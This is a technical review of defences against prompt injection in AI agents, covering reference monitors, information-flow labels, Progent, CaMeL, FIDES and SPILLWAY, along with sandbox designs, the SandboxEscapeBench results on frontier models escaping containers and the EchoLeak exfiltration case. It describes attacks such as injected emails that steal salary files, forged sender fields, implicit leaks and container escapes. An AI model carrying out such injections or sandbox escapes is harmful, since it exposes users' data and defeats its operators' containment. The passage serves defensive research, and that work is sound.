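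### The value of an imperfect defence

Defenders can reply that a defence can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every attacker. Suppose someone sends the same malicious email to 1,000 assistants. If it would cause 500 thefts without a defence and 50 with one, the defence prevents 450 thefts. Nasr and colleagues accept a version of this argument for classifiers, which are easy to install and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Narisetty and colleagues argue that in-model defences are useful as one layer among several, because they reduce the number of incidents but can't guarantee a limit on it.

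The reply is convincing for mass attacks whose damage is small or reversible. It is much weaker when an attacker wants a company's salary file enough to make a hundred tailored attempts, because the attacker can keep revising the email until one version works. The reply also assumes that the defence doesn't make the agent much slower or less useful. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, including some that work outside the model, and found none that combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. They also warn that many benchmarks overrate defences that suppress whatever the agent reads, because the user's prompt in those tests already contains everything the agent needs to know about its task. With such a defence, an assistant that has to follow a colleague's emailed directions would lose more of its usefulness than the scores suggest.

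## Tests of rules enforced outside the model

Adaptive attackers have beaten most defences that depend on a model recognising an injection, so many researchers now rely on external enforcement, in which ordinary software decides whether a tool call may run. In the inbox example, it is hard for that software to stop the salary file from being sent out without also blocking the user's own mail.

### Ideas from older systems

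Most of these designs use ideas that are decades old. In a planning study for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) described the reference monitor, a component that checks every access against a policy. Programs must not be able to bypass it, attackers must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. An agent's reference monitor naturally belongs in the harness, just before a tool call runs. Narisetty and colleagues use Anderson's requirements as a checklist for modern designs. For instance, a system is hard to verify if a language model writes its policy.

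*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out principles that include complete mediation (check every access), least privilege (give a program only the permissions its job needs) and fail-safe defaults (refuse whatever no rule allows). Under least privilege, an assistant that only has to summarise an inbox would not have permission to send mail.

Hardy (1988) called a program a "confused deputy" when someone else tricks it into misusing its permissions. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) applies the idea to agents. The attacker in the inbox example can't open the salary file, but the assistant can. One remedy is a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. If the user's request came with a token for the inbox alone, the assistant would have no general file-reading permission for an attacker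 to exploit.

Under Biba's integrity model (1977), a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's trust level, and no program may change anything above its own level. An assistant that has read a stranger's email would therefore lose the right to make payments. Narisetty and colleagues point out that both rules are necessary, since the first marks the program as contaminated and the second blocks the action.

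Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave every piece of data a label. A result computed from several pieces gets the least restrictive label that covers them all:

```
trusted + untrusted  →  untrusted
public  + secret     →  secret
```

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that systems commonly use these two-level labels for integrity and confidentiality.

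### Two models, one without tools

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant between two models. A planner reads the user's request and calls tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The harness passes material between them by storing it under variable names. The inbox task would go as follows:

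1. The planner asks for the morning's emails. The harness stores them as `emails` and shows the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise `emails`, and the harness stores the answer as `summary`.
3. The planner tells the harness to show `summary` to the user.

The attacker's email may still cause the quarantined model to write a false summary. But that model can't open the salary file, and the planner never reads the email's request to open it.

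Hiding data from the planner also limits the tasks it can do. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call a task data-independent if the same tool calls and final response solve it whatever the data contain. A planner that only passes variables around can handle these tasks, but it can't complete the jobs due today in a to-do app, because it would have to read them to choose its tool calls.

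A variable can also contain the wrong value. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, the quarantined model may have to identify that document. Hostile text in the meeting notes could change its answer, and the planner would send the wrong file. Willison later acknowledged a flaw in his pattern and welcomed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that turns the request into a program and checks where each step's data may go. In the comparison by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens.

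### Following labels through the inbox

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft combined the two-model pattern with Denning's labels in a system called FIDES. Each message in the conversation has an integrity label and can have a set of permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people permitted to read both can read the result.

Suppose the harness allows outgoing mail only if everything the planner has read is trusted and every recipient may read all of it. The labels in the inbox attack would then be:

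| What the planner has read | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Everyone |
| The request and the emails | Untrusted | The user |
| The request, the emails and the salary file | Untrusted | The user |

The finance team may read the salary file but not the user's inbox, so the combined label permits only the user. The attacker's call fails both conditions, and the harness doesn't have to detect the attack. Rewording the email wouldn't help the attacker, because the labels don't depend on its wording.

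If the user asks the assistant to summarise the inbox and send the summary to a manager, the harness blocks the call to send it for the same reasons. This happens even when there is no attack, because ordinary mail from strangers is also untrusted.

FIDES recovers some of these tasks by putting data in variables, but it does so only where reading the data would change the label of the planner's context. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the planner passes it to the mail tool without reading it, so the planner chooses the tool and the recipient from the user's words alone. A more precise policy could allow untrusted text in the body of a message while requiring a trusted recipient. The manager would still have to be a permitted reader, or the user would have to approve an exception.

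If the planner needs a fact from an email, the quarantined model can answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no to "Does the client propose a meeting?" A single yes or no can't carry an address or a new instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. An attacker might still cause the model to give the wrong answer, but can't do much else with it.

These defences don't cover requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because the untrusted text has to determine the action. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences. The usual solution is to ask the user for approval, but the attacker can try to deceive the user, and repeated requests can tire users into approving everything.

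FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when it used suitable policies. When the policy checks were off, every planner tested, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks, so hiding data was not enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. AgentDojo is a static benchmark, but the labels, if correct, would also block reworded attacks.

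### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a check between the agent and its tools without changing the agent's design. The check enforces a policy, a list of rules about tool names and arguments. If no rule allows a call, Progent blocks it and returns an error, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The list of permitted calls changes as the agent works:

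```
At the start:              search for Alice's email
After reading it:          + read mail, look up Slack account, send Slack message
After finding the account: send Slack messages only to "alice"
After reading the mail:    no change
```

One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The agent tries to do so, but no rule allows it to send email, so the call fails. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

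A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates to it. A solver, a program that can decide whether one set of logical rules permits more than another, then classifies each update. Updates that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while any that add permissions need approval. An attacker who tricks the model into proposing new permissions still needs that approval to get them.

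This guarantee depends on approving the right updates. Alice's email adds permissions her task needs, but an attacker could request more by email in the same way. The approver can't refuse every addition without making Alice's task impossible, or accept them all without removing the protection. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of updates in AgentDojo needed approval, so asking a person may be practical, although the person could still choose wrongly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are easy to get wrong.

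On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another fixed set of attacks, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues also attacked the policy-writing model, with every addition approved automatically. According to Narisetty and colleagues, these attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

### Independent tests of Progent

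In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that served as both the agent and the policy writer. They took the first eight user tasks in three AgentDojo environments, paired them with every attacker goal and ran the whole test three times. Attacks succeeded at these average rates:

| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
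|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template that presented the attacker's goal as a necessary step the user had already authorised. This was meant to get the policy-writing model to permit it. On average, the attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its gentler wording was also less persuasive to the agent. The 2.6% may therefore be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to the strength of the defence.

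These percentages come from small counts. In the Slack test, which had 40 pairs run three times each, successes fell from 13 (10.8%) to 5 (4.2%) in 120 attempts. In banking, they rose from 4 to 8 in 216 attempts. The three runs used identical settings and should largely repeat one another, so they provide little evidence about how other tasks would turn out.

The Workspace results can't show whether a defence helps, because the model did not follow the injected instructions there even without one. Without Workspace, the averages become about 39%, 6% and 4%. Progent clearly helped against the standard attack in this test. But Narisetty and colleagues did not try an automated search for attacks or an attack designed to use only permitted tools, and they present the result as one small data point.

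Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and runs with Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls. Policies written by a stronger model might have blocked fewer legitimate actions.

Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) ran a harder test in *SPILLWAY*, replaying injections that an attack tool called AutoDojo had optimised against Progent. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, these succeeded 10% to 12% of the time in three environments, compared with 33% to 57% against an undefended agent. The standard attack had succeeded against Progent 3% to 10% of the time in the same environments. Optimisation therefore helped the attacker, though the rates are far below those that adaptive attacks reached against most in-model defences. Because the replayed injections were fixed, an attacker who kept searching might do better.

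### Corrupted arguments and false senders

A rule that permits a tool may still let an attacker choose one of its arguments. Agents often need values from untrusted sources. If a user asks an agent to send Alice the quarterly report, the agent has to get the file's identifier from a search result. The same result might also contain an instruction to send a copy to someone else. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* therefore distinguishes information that fills in a task the user authorised from information that expands what the user authorised.

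One approach is to restrict which source may supply each argument of a tool call. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, describe a user who wants tables extracted from two PDFs and an issue created in a named GitHub repository. Text from the PDFs may fill the spreadsheet cells, but only the user may supply the repository name. This rule prevents the issue from going to a different repository, whether because of hidden text in a PDF or because the agent mistakes a table heading for the repository name.

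Zheng and colleagues tested their checker on events replayed from existing benchmarks. When they merged all the sources into one trusted category, it accepted 3,593 (94%) of the 3,823 events it should have refused. This shows that the checker relies on distinguishing between sources, but the replay didn't measure how often live attacks would succeed.

SPILLWAY applies a similar idea to the destination of an action. A mail tool usually returns the sender's address in a separate field from the body of the message. Somewhat simplified, the rule is:

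```
Allow a destination if
    the user named it,
    or a read-only tool returned it in an identity field
       and it does not also appear in free text
```

The assistant can reply to a colleague, whose address is in the sender field, but it cannot write to an address that appears only in the body of an email. SPILLWAY also deletes text that matches fixed rules for detecting injections, and a local model may reconsider some refusals.

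None of 2,847 attempts to use AgentDojo's standard attack against SPILLWAY succeeded, across three models. The agent completed 47.4% of its tasks under attack, compared with 41.7% with no defence, partly because SPILLWAY deletes text that would have distracted it. Some of the deletion rules match the benchmark's attack format, which makes the test easier, but on Qwen3-8B the destination check stopped every attack even without the deletions. The study's optimised attacks were developed against other systems, so SPILLWAY has not yet been tested against an attacker who searches for its particular weaknesses.

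SPILLWAY's rule assumes that attackers write only free text, but anyone who sends an email also controls the sender field. Lim and colleagues tested a version in which the hostile emails came from the attacker's own address. Only one of the 126 attacks worked on the undefended agent, and SPILLWAY stopped it because the body of the email repeated the attacker's address. If the email had only asked for a reply with the salary file attached, the address would apparently have passed the check.

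Attackers can also imitate metadata inside ordinary text. Lim and colleagues cite a study in which this attack defeated most of the defences tested, but not CaMeL's strict policy.

All of these systems depend on the first label being correct, but text that the user pasted from a stranger may wrongly count as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues also report that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Zheng and colleagues' prototype is stricter and doesn't let text of unclear origin supply sensitive arguments.

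### Influence without copying

Information can also escape without being copied. Suppose a hostile email asks the assistant to open one web page if the user's salary is above a certain figure and another if it isn't. Neither address contains the salary, but the owner of the pages learns whether it is above that figure. This is called an implicit flow, and a system that tracks only copies of data will miss it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's own developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind, one of which works by triggering an error. Costa and colleagues define their guarantee in terms of explicit secrecy and say this is enough against most practical injections.

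Untrusted text can compromise a tool call by influencing the agent's choices, even if none of that text appears in the call. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that copies a tool name from a trusted list but chooses that name because of untrusted text. The paper's system therefore records what may have influenced each sensitive argument and the decision to make the call at all. It treats summaries and stored notes as untrusted if untrusted text influenced them, and it refuses any call whose influences it can't determine.

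The harness can't determine which words in the context window led the model to a particular choice. It can treat all of them as having done so, but the first version of the label policy blocked the user's message to the manager for that reason. Separating the planner from the quarantined model leads to fewer such blocks because the planner receives less untrusted text.

### False answers

An injection can do harm without causing any tool call the user didn't want. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews a scientific paper containing the claim that leading experts consider it the best work in its field. The agent gives the paper too favourable a review.

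They propose a property called judgment integrity. If q is the user's question, d the document and δ an addition that shouldn't change the correct answer, the agent's judgment J must stay the same:

```
J(q, d + δ) = J(q, d)
```

Neither Progent nor CaMeL provides this property. It would also be hard for a harness to enforce, since deciding whether an addition should change the answer requires understanding the question. The property seems more useful for designing tests, because the researcher knows the right answer in advance. For the inbox assistant, a test could check whether a sentence in a stranger's email makes the summary omit an urgent message from someone else.

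### Tools that misbehave

Progent and CaMeL also depend on tools working as described. Qu and colleagues give the example of an image-generation skill (a third-party add-on) that secretly reads the user's login keys and sends them elsewhere. The agent makes one permitted call to generate an image, and the theft happens inside the tool.

Reviewing tools before installation helps, but it can miss leaks caused by a tool's written instructions. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two mail skills with identical code. The instructions for one tell the model to fill the message from a fixed template, while those for the other tell it to copy in a password. A reviewer who examines only the code can't tell them apart, so neither skill can safely be exempted from later checks. The paper proves this only for review methods that give the same verdict on a safe version and a leaking one.

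PACE therefore checks each call just before it runs. It keeps a graph of where values came from and uses it to determine whether the call would complete a path from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect. If so, PACE can cut the path, usually by blocking the call. It also checks whether the call's effects fall within permissions derived from the user's request. This second check is necessary because a legitimate action can involve untrusted data.

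On eight benchmarks with models from three families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. However, its formal guarantee does not cover the version tested, which could restore a call that the path check had blocked if the user's request authorised the call's effects. Restoring calls makes the agent more useful but may reconnect the path. Most of the measured protection came from the authorisation check.

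An adaptive search failed against all 30 of its targets. If the targets were a random sample, a true success rate of nearly 10% would still be compatible with this result at the 95% level. PACE can detect a secret that the agent has re-encoded in certain standard ways, but it may miss one that has been paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. It also can't monitor what happens inside a tool, so a sandbox would have to contain the dishonest image skill.

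### Authorisation after a summary

Progent derives its permissions from the user's request, so it has to identify which words the user wrote. Compaction, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary written by a model, makes this harder. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic compactions recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In every case, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. Software that takes the latest user message as the request will then attribute the summary to the user, including anything in it that came from an attacker.

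In one experiment by Fei and colleagues, a user gives an agent their landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice comes from an attacker and states a different account number, but contains no instruction. The conversation is then compacted into a summary, and the user asks the agent to pay the rent. When Progent derived a policy from the summary, the policy permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, and in 59% with a second policy-writing model. Policies derived from the user's own words never permitted it. An agent acting under policies derived from the summary paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

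Progent's standard integrations avoid this by deriving the policy once per session, whereas Fei and colleagues derived a new one for each request. They had good reason to do so, because the agent completed the second task in 41 of 60 two-task sessions when the policy was updated for each request, compared with 7 of 60 under a single fixed policy.

Better summaries would solve only part of the problem. Two recent OpenAI models marked injected instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address. They rarely marked an account number that appeared as ordinary data, because a forged notice can look just like a real one. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees only the text:

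```
P(accept a value from a real record) − P(accept a value from a forged one)  ≤  TV
```

TV is the total variation distance between what the system reads when the record is real and what it reads when the record is forged. If TV is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of real account numbers must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the forgery is perfect, TV is 0 and the system must accept real and forged account numbers equally often.

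The proposed solution gives the policy writer different text than it gives the agent. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives. At compaction, the harness copies those messages unchanged and adds a tag that covers the complete list and its order. Before Progent writes a new policy, a gate checks the tags and passes on only the user's messages. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the policy permits nothing. The agent can still read the compaction summary.

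When the agent read the summary and Progent used the gate, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked sessions. Eight attacks on the gate itself also failed to insert text, though an attacker who can tamper with the records can still stop the agent from acting. The gate also doesn't help if the user tells the agent to pay whichever account the notice gives, because the user has then let the document determine the account.

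In October 2026, OpenAI made a related change to Guardian, which reviews Codex's actions, so that it attributes summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues tested the versions before and after the change by rewriting saved summaries to claim that the user wanted to pay an attacker. The earlier version approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases and the later version in none. Fei and colleagues have run their own gate only on replayed benchmark sessions and have not yet built it into a production harness.

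## Measuring whether agents can leave a container

The harness can check a tool call before it runs, but it can't control everything the resulting program does. For example, a script the agent has written and run can open files and start other programs without another tool call. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* favours limits set in the operating system, such as those a sandbox provides, because they cover every program the agent starts, even indirectly.

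On a conventional server, an attacker normally has to find a flaw before running any code, and a sandbox then limits the damage. A coding agent runs code as part of its job, so the sandbox is the first barrier against hostile code. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, therefore assume an attacker who can already run commands inside the sandbox.

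### What a sandbox shares with the host

Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, for access to files, memory and the network. They ask for this access through system calls. The main kinds of sandbox differ in what answers those calls:

| Sandbox | What answers the agent's system calls | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The host's kernel, which refuses forbidden calls | The kernel, plus any files and network access the rules allow |
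| Container | The host's kernel, which gives the container its own view of files and processes | The kernel |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | The host's kernel, through a limited set of calls |
| MicroVM | A separate kernel in a small virtual machine | The hardware, and the host's kernel through the virtual machine software |

Process restrictions are the lightest option. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, for example, uses the operating system's built-in restrictions and sends network traffic through a proxy that filters it by domain, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). *Sandlock* (2026) argues that heavier options aren't justified for the short programs agents often run, such as a Python script that finishes in 50 milliseconds. Sandlock's restrictions are meant to take effect in under 10 milliseconds.

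Containers combine several features of the Linux kernel. Some give each container its own view of the system, others limit its use of memory and processor time, and a filter blocks certain system calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the filter as the most important of these for security, but a strict filter breaks programs. A trivial program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, needed 224. The host's kernel handles every call the filter allows, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that a single kernel flaw can therefore be enough for an escape.

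gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry is written in Go, a memory-safe language, and handles system calls itself. It never passes them straight through, although it makes a limited number of its own calls to the host's kernel. This takes extra time. In the healthcare agents described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, at most 1% of the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model took to respond. File reads had an overhead of 20% to 40%, which might matter more to a coding agent that builds large projects.

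A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel. The processor and a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, isolate it from the host. Agache and colleagues designed Firecracker, which Amazon uses for small virtual machines called microVMs, on the assumption that an attacker may control the kernel inside. Inside a virtual machine, a kernel flaw that would let an attacker out of a container would give control of only that virtual machine. Reaching the host would normally take another flaw, either in the hypervisor or in something the virtual machine shares with the host.

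The hypervisor is also software, so its size matters. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, an older program that does a similar job, has more than 1.4 million. But Firecracker also relies on about 120,000 lines of virtualisation code in the host's kernel. Firecracker starts a microVM in under 125 milliseconds, which is a long delay for a 50-millisecond script but hardly noticeable in an agent session of several minutes.

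Hosted services for running agents' code, such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox, use Firecracker, according to *SideKernel* (2026). Marchand and colleagues report that many open-source agents and tools on developers' own machines use ordinary containers made with Docker, the most common container software.

This ranking is based mainly on how the sandboxes are built. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared test. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale that rates sandboxes from 0 (no enforcement) to 4 (the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox). The project behind the scale has scored 26 products, but it inferred nearly all the scores from documentation,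 so they are weak evidence of how well the products work under attack.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

SandboxEscapeBench tests models directly, though only against containers. Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness in one of three layers:

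- **Orchestration (4 tasks):** the software that manages groups of containers.
- **Runtime (8 tasks):** the software that runs a container, and the container's settings.
- **Kernel (6 tasks):** the kernel the container shares with its host.

To make escapes safe, the researchers ran each container inside a virtual machine, which served as the host for the test and kept escaped models separate from the real host. They put a file containing a secret string in the virtual machine, outside the container. A model succeeds if it leaves the container and submits the string.

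In each attempt, the model gets a command line inside the container, with administrator rights there in most tasks, but no search tool. It is told that it is in a container and should escape, but not which weakness is present. In the first round, each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need to solve them. Two other experts rated the tasks independently and largely agreed. No two ratings of the same task differed by more than two points.

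During development, models also found four unintended routes to the secret string through weaknesses in the test environment. Two of them used default login settings in the virtual machine. The researchers closed each route and checked the records of successful attempts for others. Their warning that safe containers need careful configuration is supported by the fact that they made these mistakes themselves while studying container security.

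### The first results

The two strongest models solved all the tasks at the lowest two levels, which mostly involve common configuration mistakes such as giving a container too many privileges. The table shows the share of completed attempts that succeeded:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Expert's estimated time | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% | 67% |
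| 2 | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 41% | 41% | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 to 2 hours | 0% | 14% | 0% |

At difficulty 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 14 of 35 planned attempts, and Marchand and colleagues report this rate as 0.40 in their text. Their table lists 41% because it excludes one attempt by each model that did not finish.

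The text also reports no successes at difficulties 4 and 5, but the full results include two by Opus 4.5 on one difficulty 5 task. Opus 4.5 had found one of the unplanned routes in that task, which may explain the discrepancy.

Marchand and colleagues also give different overall figures for Opus 4.5: 49% in their first results, 56% in the update and 52% in the full table. Counts worked out from the table suggest that these figures measure different things:

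```
44 successes / 90 planned attempts                  = 49%
44 successes / 84 completed attempts                = 52%
10 tasks solved at least once / 18 tasks            = 56%
```

With only five attempts per task, the results for individual tasks are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are:

```
5 successes in 5 attempts:   5 / (5 + 1.96²)      = 57%   to  100%
0 successes in 5 attempts:   0%   to   1.96² / (5 + 1.96²)  = 43%
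```

A model that failed a task five times might therefore still solve it fairly often. Success also rose steadily with the number of tokens a model could use. Many attempts cost about a dollar each, so an attacker could afford to make many more than the researchers did.

Some low scores may reflect a model's unwillingness to continue. GPT-5.2's overall success rate was 27%, against about 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 stopped early in 92% of its failed attempts, and its messages contained refusal-like language in about 46% of all attempts. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. A tendency to refuse is useful in a deployed agent, but it makes the benchmark a poor guide to what the model could do if an attacker persuaded it to continue.

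Telling the models which weakness was present roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5's. Opus 4.5 could apparently exploit some weaknesses that it failed to find by itself.

### The update

Within two months, Marchand and colleagues tested four newer models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts:

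| Difficulty | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 3 | 69% | 71% | 66% | 86% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 33% | 47% | 47% | 87% |
| All attempts | 66% | 68% | 64% | 84% |

These models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit in the first round, so part of the improvement over Opus 4.5 may come from the larger budget. But Mythos Preview had the same limit as the other three, so the budget can't explain its lead over them.

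Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, but it did not solve all of them reliably. On one task at difficulty 4, it succeeded in only one of five attempts. If its true success rate on that task was 20%, it had a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of failing all five. This matters little for security if an attacker can keep trying, but it matters for claims about how complete the model's abilities are.

All four models did better at difficulty 5 than at difficulty 4. The ratings estimate how long a task takes a person, which seems to be an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. Difficulty 4 also has only two tasks, so anything unusual about either one has a large effect on the results at that level.

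In the longer attempts, models sometimes broke the container or the virtual machine while trying to escape and could not continue. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and in 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. Marchand and colleagues count these attempts as failures because a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and stop the agent. They also warn that the crashes make it hard to tell whether the models had reached the limit of their abilities on the harder tasks.

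The public tasks can no longer show much improvement in the strongest models. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* says the institute keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations.

### What the benchmark leaves out

For an agent to escape in practice, there has to be a usable weakness, the agent has to try to use it, and the attempt has to succeed:

```
P(escape) = P(weakness present)
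            × P(agent tries | weakness present)
            × P(success | weakness present and agent tries)
```

SandboxEscapeBench measures only the last of these probabilities. The researchers planted a publicly known weakness in every container, so Mythos Preview's 84% success rate doesn't mean it could leave 84% of the containers in use. Careful configuration and prompt security updates would remove the kinds of weakness in the test, but not flaws that nobody has reported yet.

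The instructions also told the agent to escape. They said it was working for an ethical security company and had permission to do whatever the challenge required. The results therefore don't measure how often an agent would try to leave its container during ordinary work. A prompt injection could supply a similar instruction, but the agent might not follow it.

Nobody monitored the attempts in order to stop them, and the agent didn't have to hide its actions. At a company that watches its systems closely, staff might notice an agent searching for weaknesses well before it found one.

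The benchmark could also underestimate some agents. The models worked in a simple loop without web search, long-term memory or specialised tools, and Marchand and colleagues expect that more elaborate agents might do better.

Finally, the test did not cover escapes through the hypervisor, so success against containers is not direct evidence of how well gVisor or a microVM would contain an agent. Virtual machines can also be escaped. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports a claim by researchers at Accomplish AI that they got Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a local virtual machine by using a Linux flaw that has since been fixed.

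### Advice on configuring sandboxes

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises against relying on a standard container alone as a strong security boundary. Marchand and colleagues report that it regards hypervisor isolation as the bare minimum. It recommends running a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary network access and other privileges. The benchmark supports the advice against relying on a container alone, since strong models easily escaped a container with one overlooked mistake.

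NVIDIA's security team approaches the problem from the position of a developer whose coding agent reads a hostile file. It considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to approved destinations.
- Block writing to files outside the workspace, the folder where the agent is supposed to work.
- Block changes to the agent's configuration files, even inside the workspace.

The rule about configuration files is needed because some of them contain commands that run outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit such a file can add its own commands, which will then run outside the sandbox without the agent having to break out of it. Other trusted programs on the host may create a similar risk when they act on files the agent has written.

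NVIDIA recommends six further controls. Developers should block reads outside the workspace, sandbox the whole coding application along with its add-ons, and use a virtual machine to give the sandbox its own kernel. They should also require fresh approval for every exception, keep passwords and other secrets away from the agent, and clear out sandboxes so that code and secrets don't build up in them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* goes further by recommending a new sandbox for each session, because a shared sandbox could carry hostile material from one user to the next.

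NVIDIA therefore only recommends what the NCSC considers a minimum. The two have different risks in mind. If a sandbox contains a developer's passwords and has open network access, an injected instruction can steal the passwords without an escape, and a virtual machine would not prevent this. An escape is a greater risk for a cloud service that runs code from many customers on one server, because it could expose every customer. For such a service, the NCSC's minimum seems right.

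Many products instead try to control agents with a list of forbidden commands. NVIDIA considers such lists inadequate on their own because an attacker can often run a forbidden program through a permitted one. Rashidi cites strong evidence of this from ShellSieve, a tool that used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 lists collected from GitHub. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable.

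To avoid tiring users with approval requests, NVIDIA suggests letting the agent read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files, and permitting a few specific operations elsewhere. The system would block access to the most sensitive files even if the user approved it, and would ask the user about everything else. Users should then get few enough requests to read them, although NVIDIA offers no measurements to show that they do.

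gVisor's *Security Model* warns that an attacker does not need to escape a sandbox that can reach an exploitable service over the network. In TechRadar's account of the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's models got out this way, through a flaw in the proxy that controlled their network access.

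## Security researchers' reports on shipped agents

SandboxEscapeBench measures how well models exploit weaknesses that researchers planted. Security companies and independent researchers look for unintended weaknesses in vendors' products. They usually report a flaw to the vendor privately and publish it later. Many flaws then receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

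A good report proves that a flaw existed in one version of a product. It can't show how often attackers used the flaw or how common such flaws are, because researchers choose which products to examine and rarely publish their failed attempts to find flaws. Many researchers also sell protection against the problems they describe, which is a reason to be wary of their more dramatic language, but hardly to doubt a flaw that the product's vendor has confirmed and fixed.

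### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents. The company Aim Security found that a single email from an outsider could cause Copilot to disclose internal data. It named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Security's account. An employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material, and the model followed the instructions in the email. Copilot couldn't send mail by itself, so the attack used its answer to get the data out. The answer included a web address containing the stolen data, and the employee's chat window automatically requested that address when it displayed the answer.

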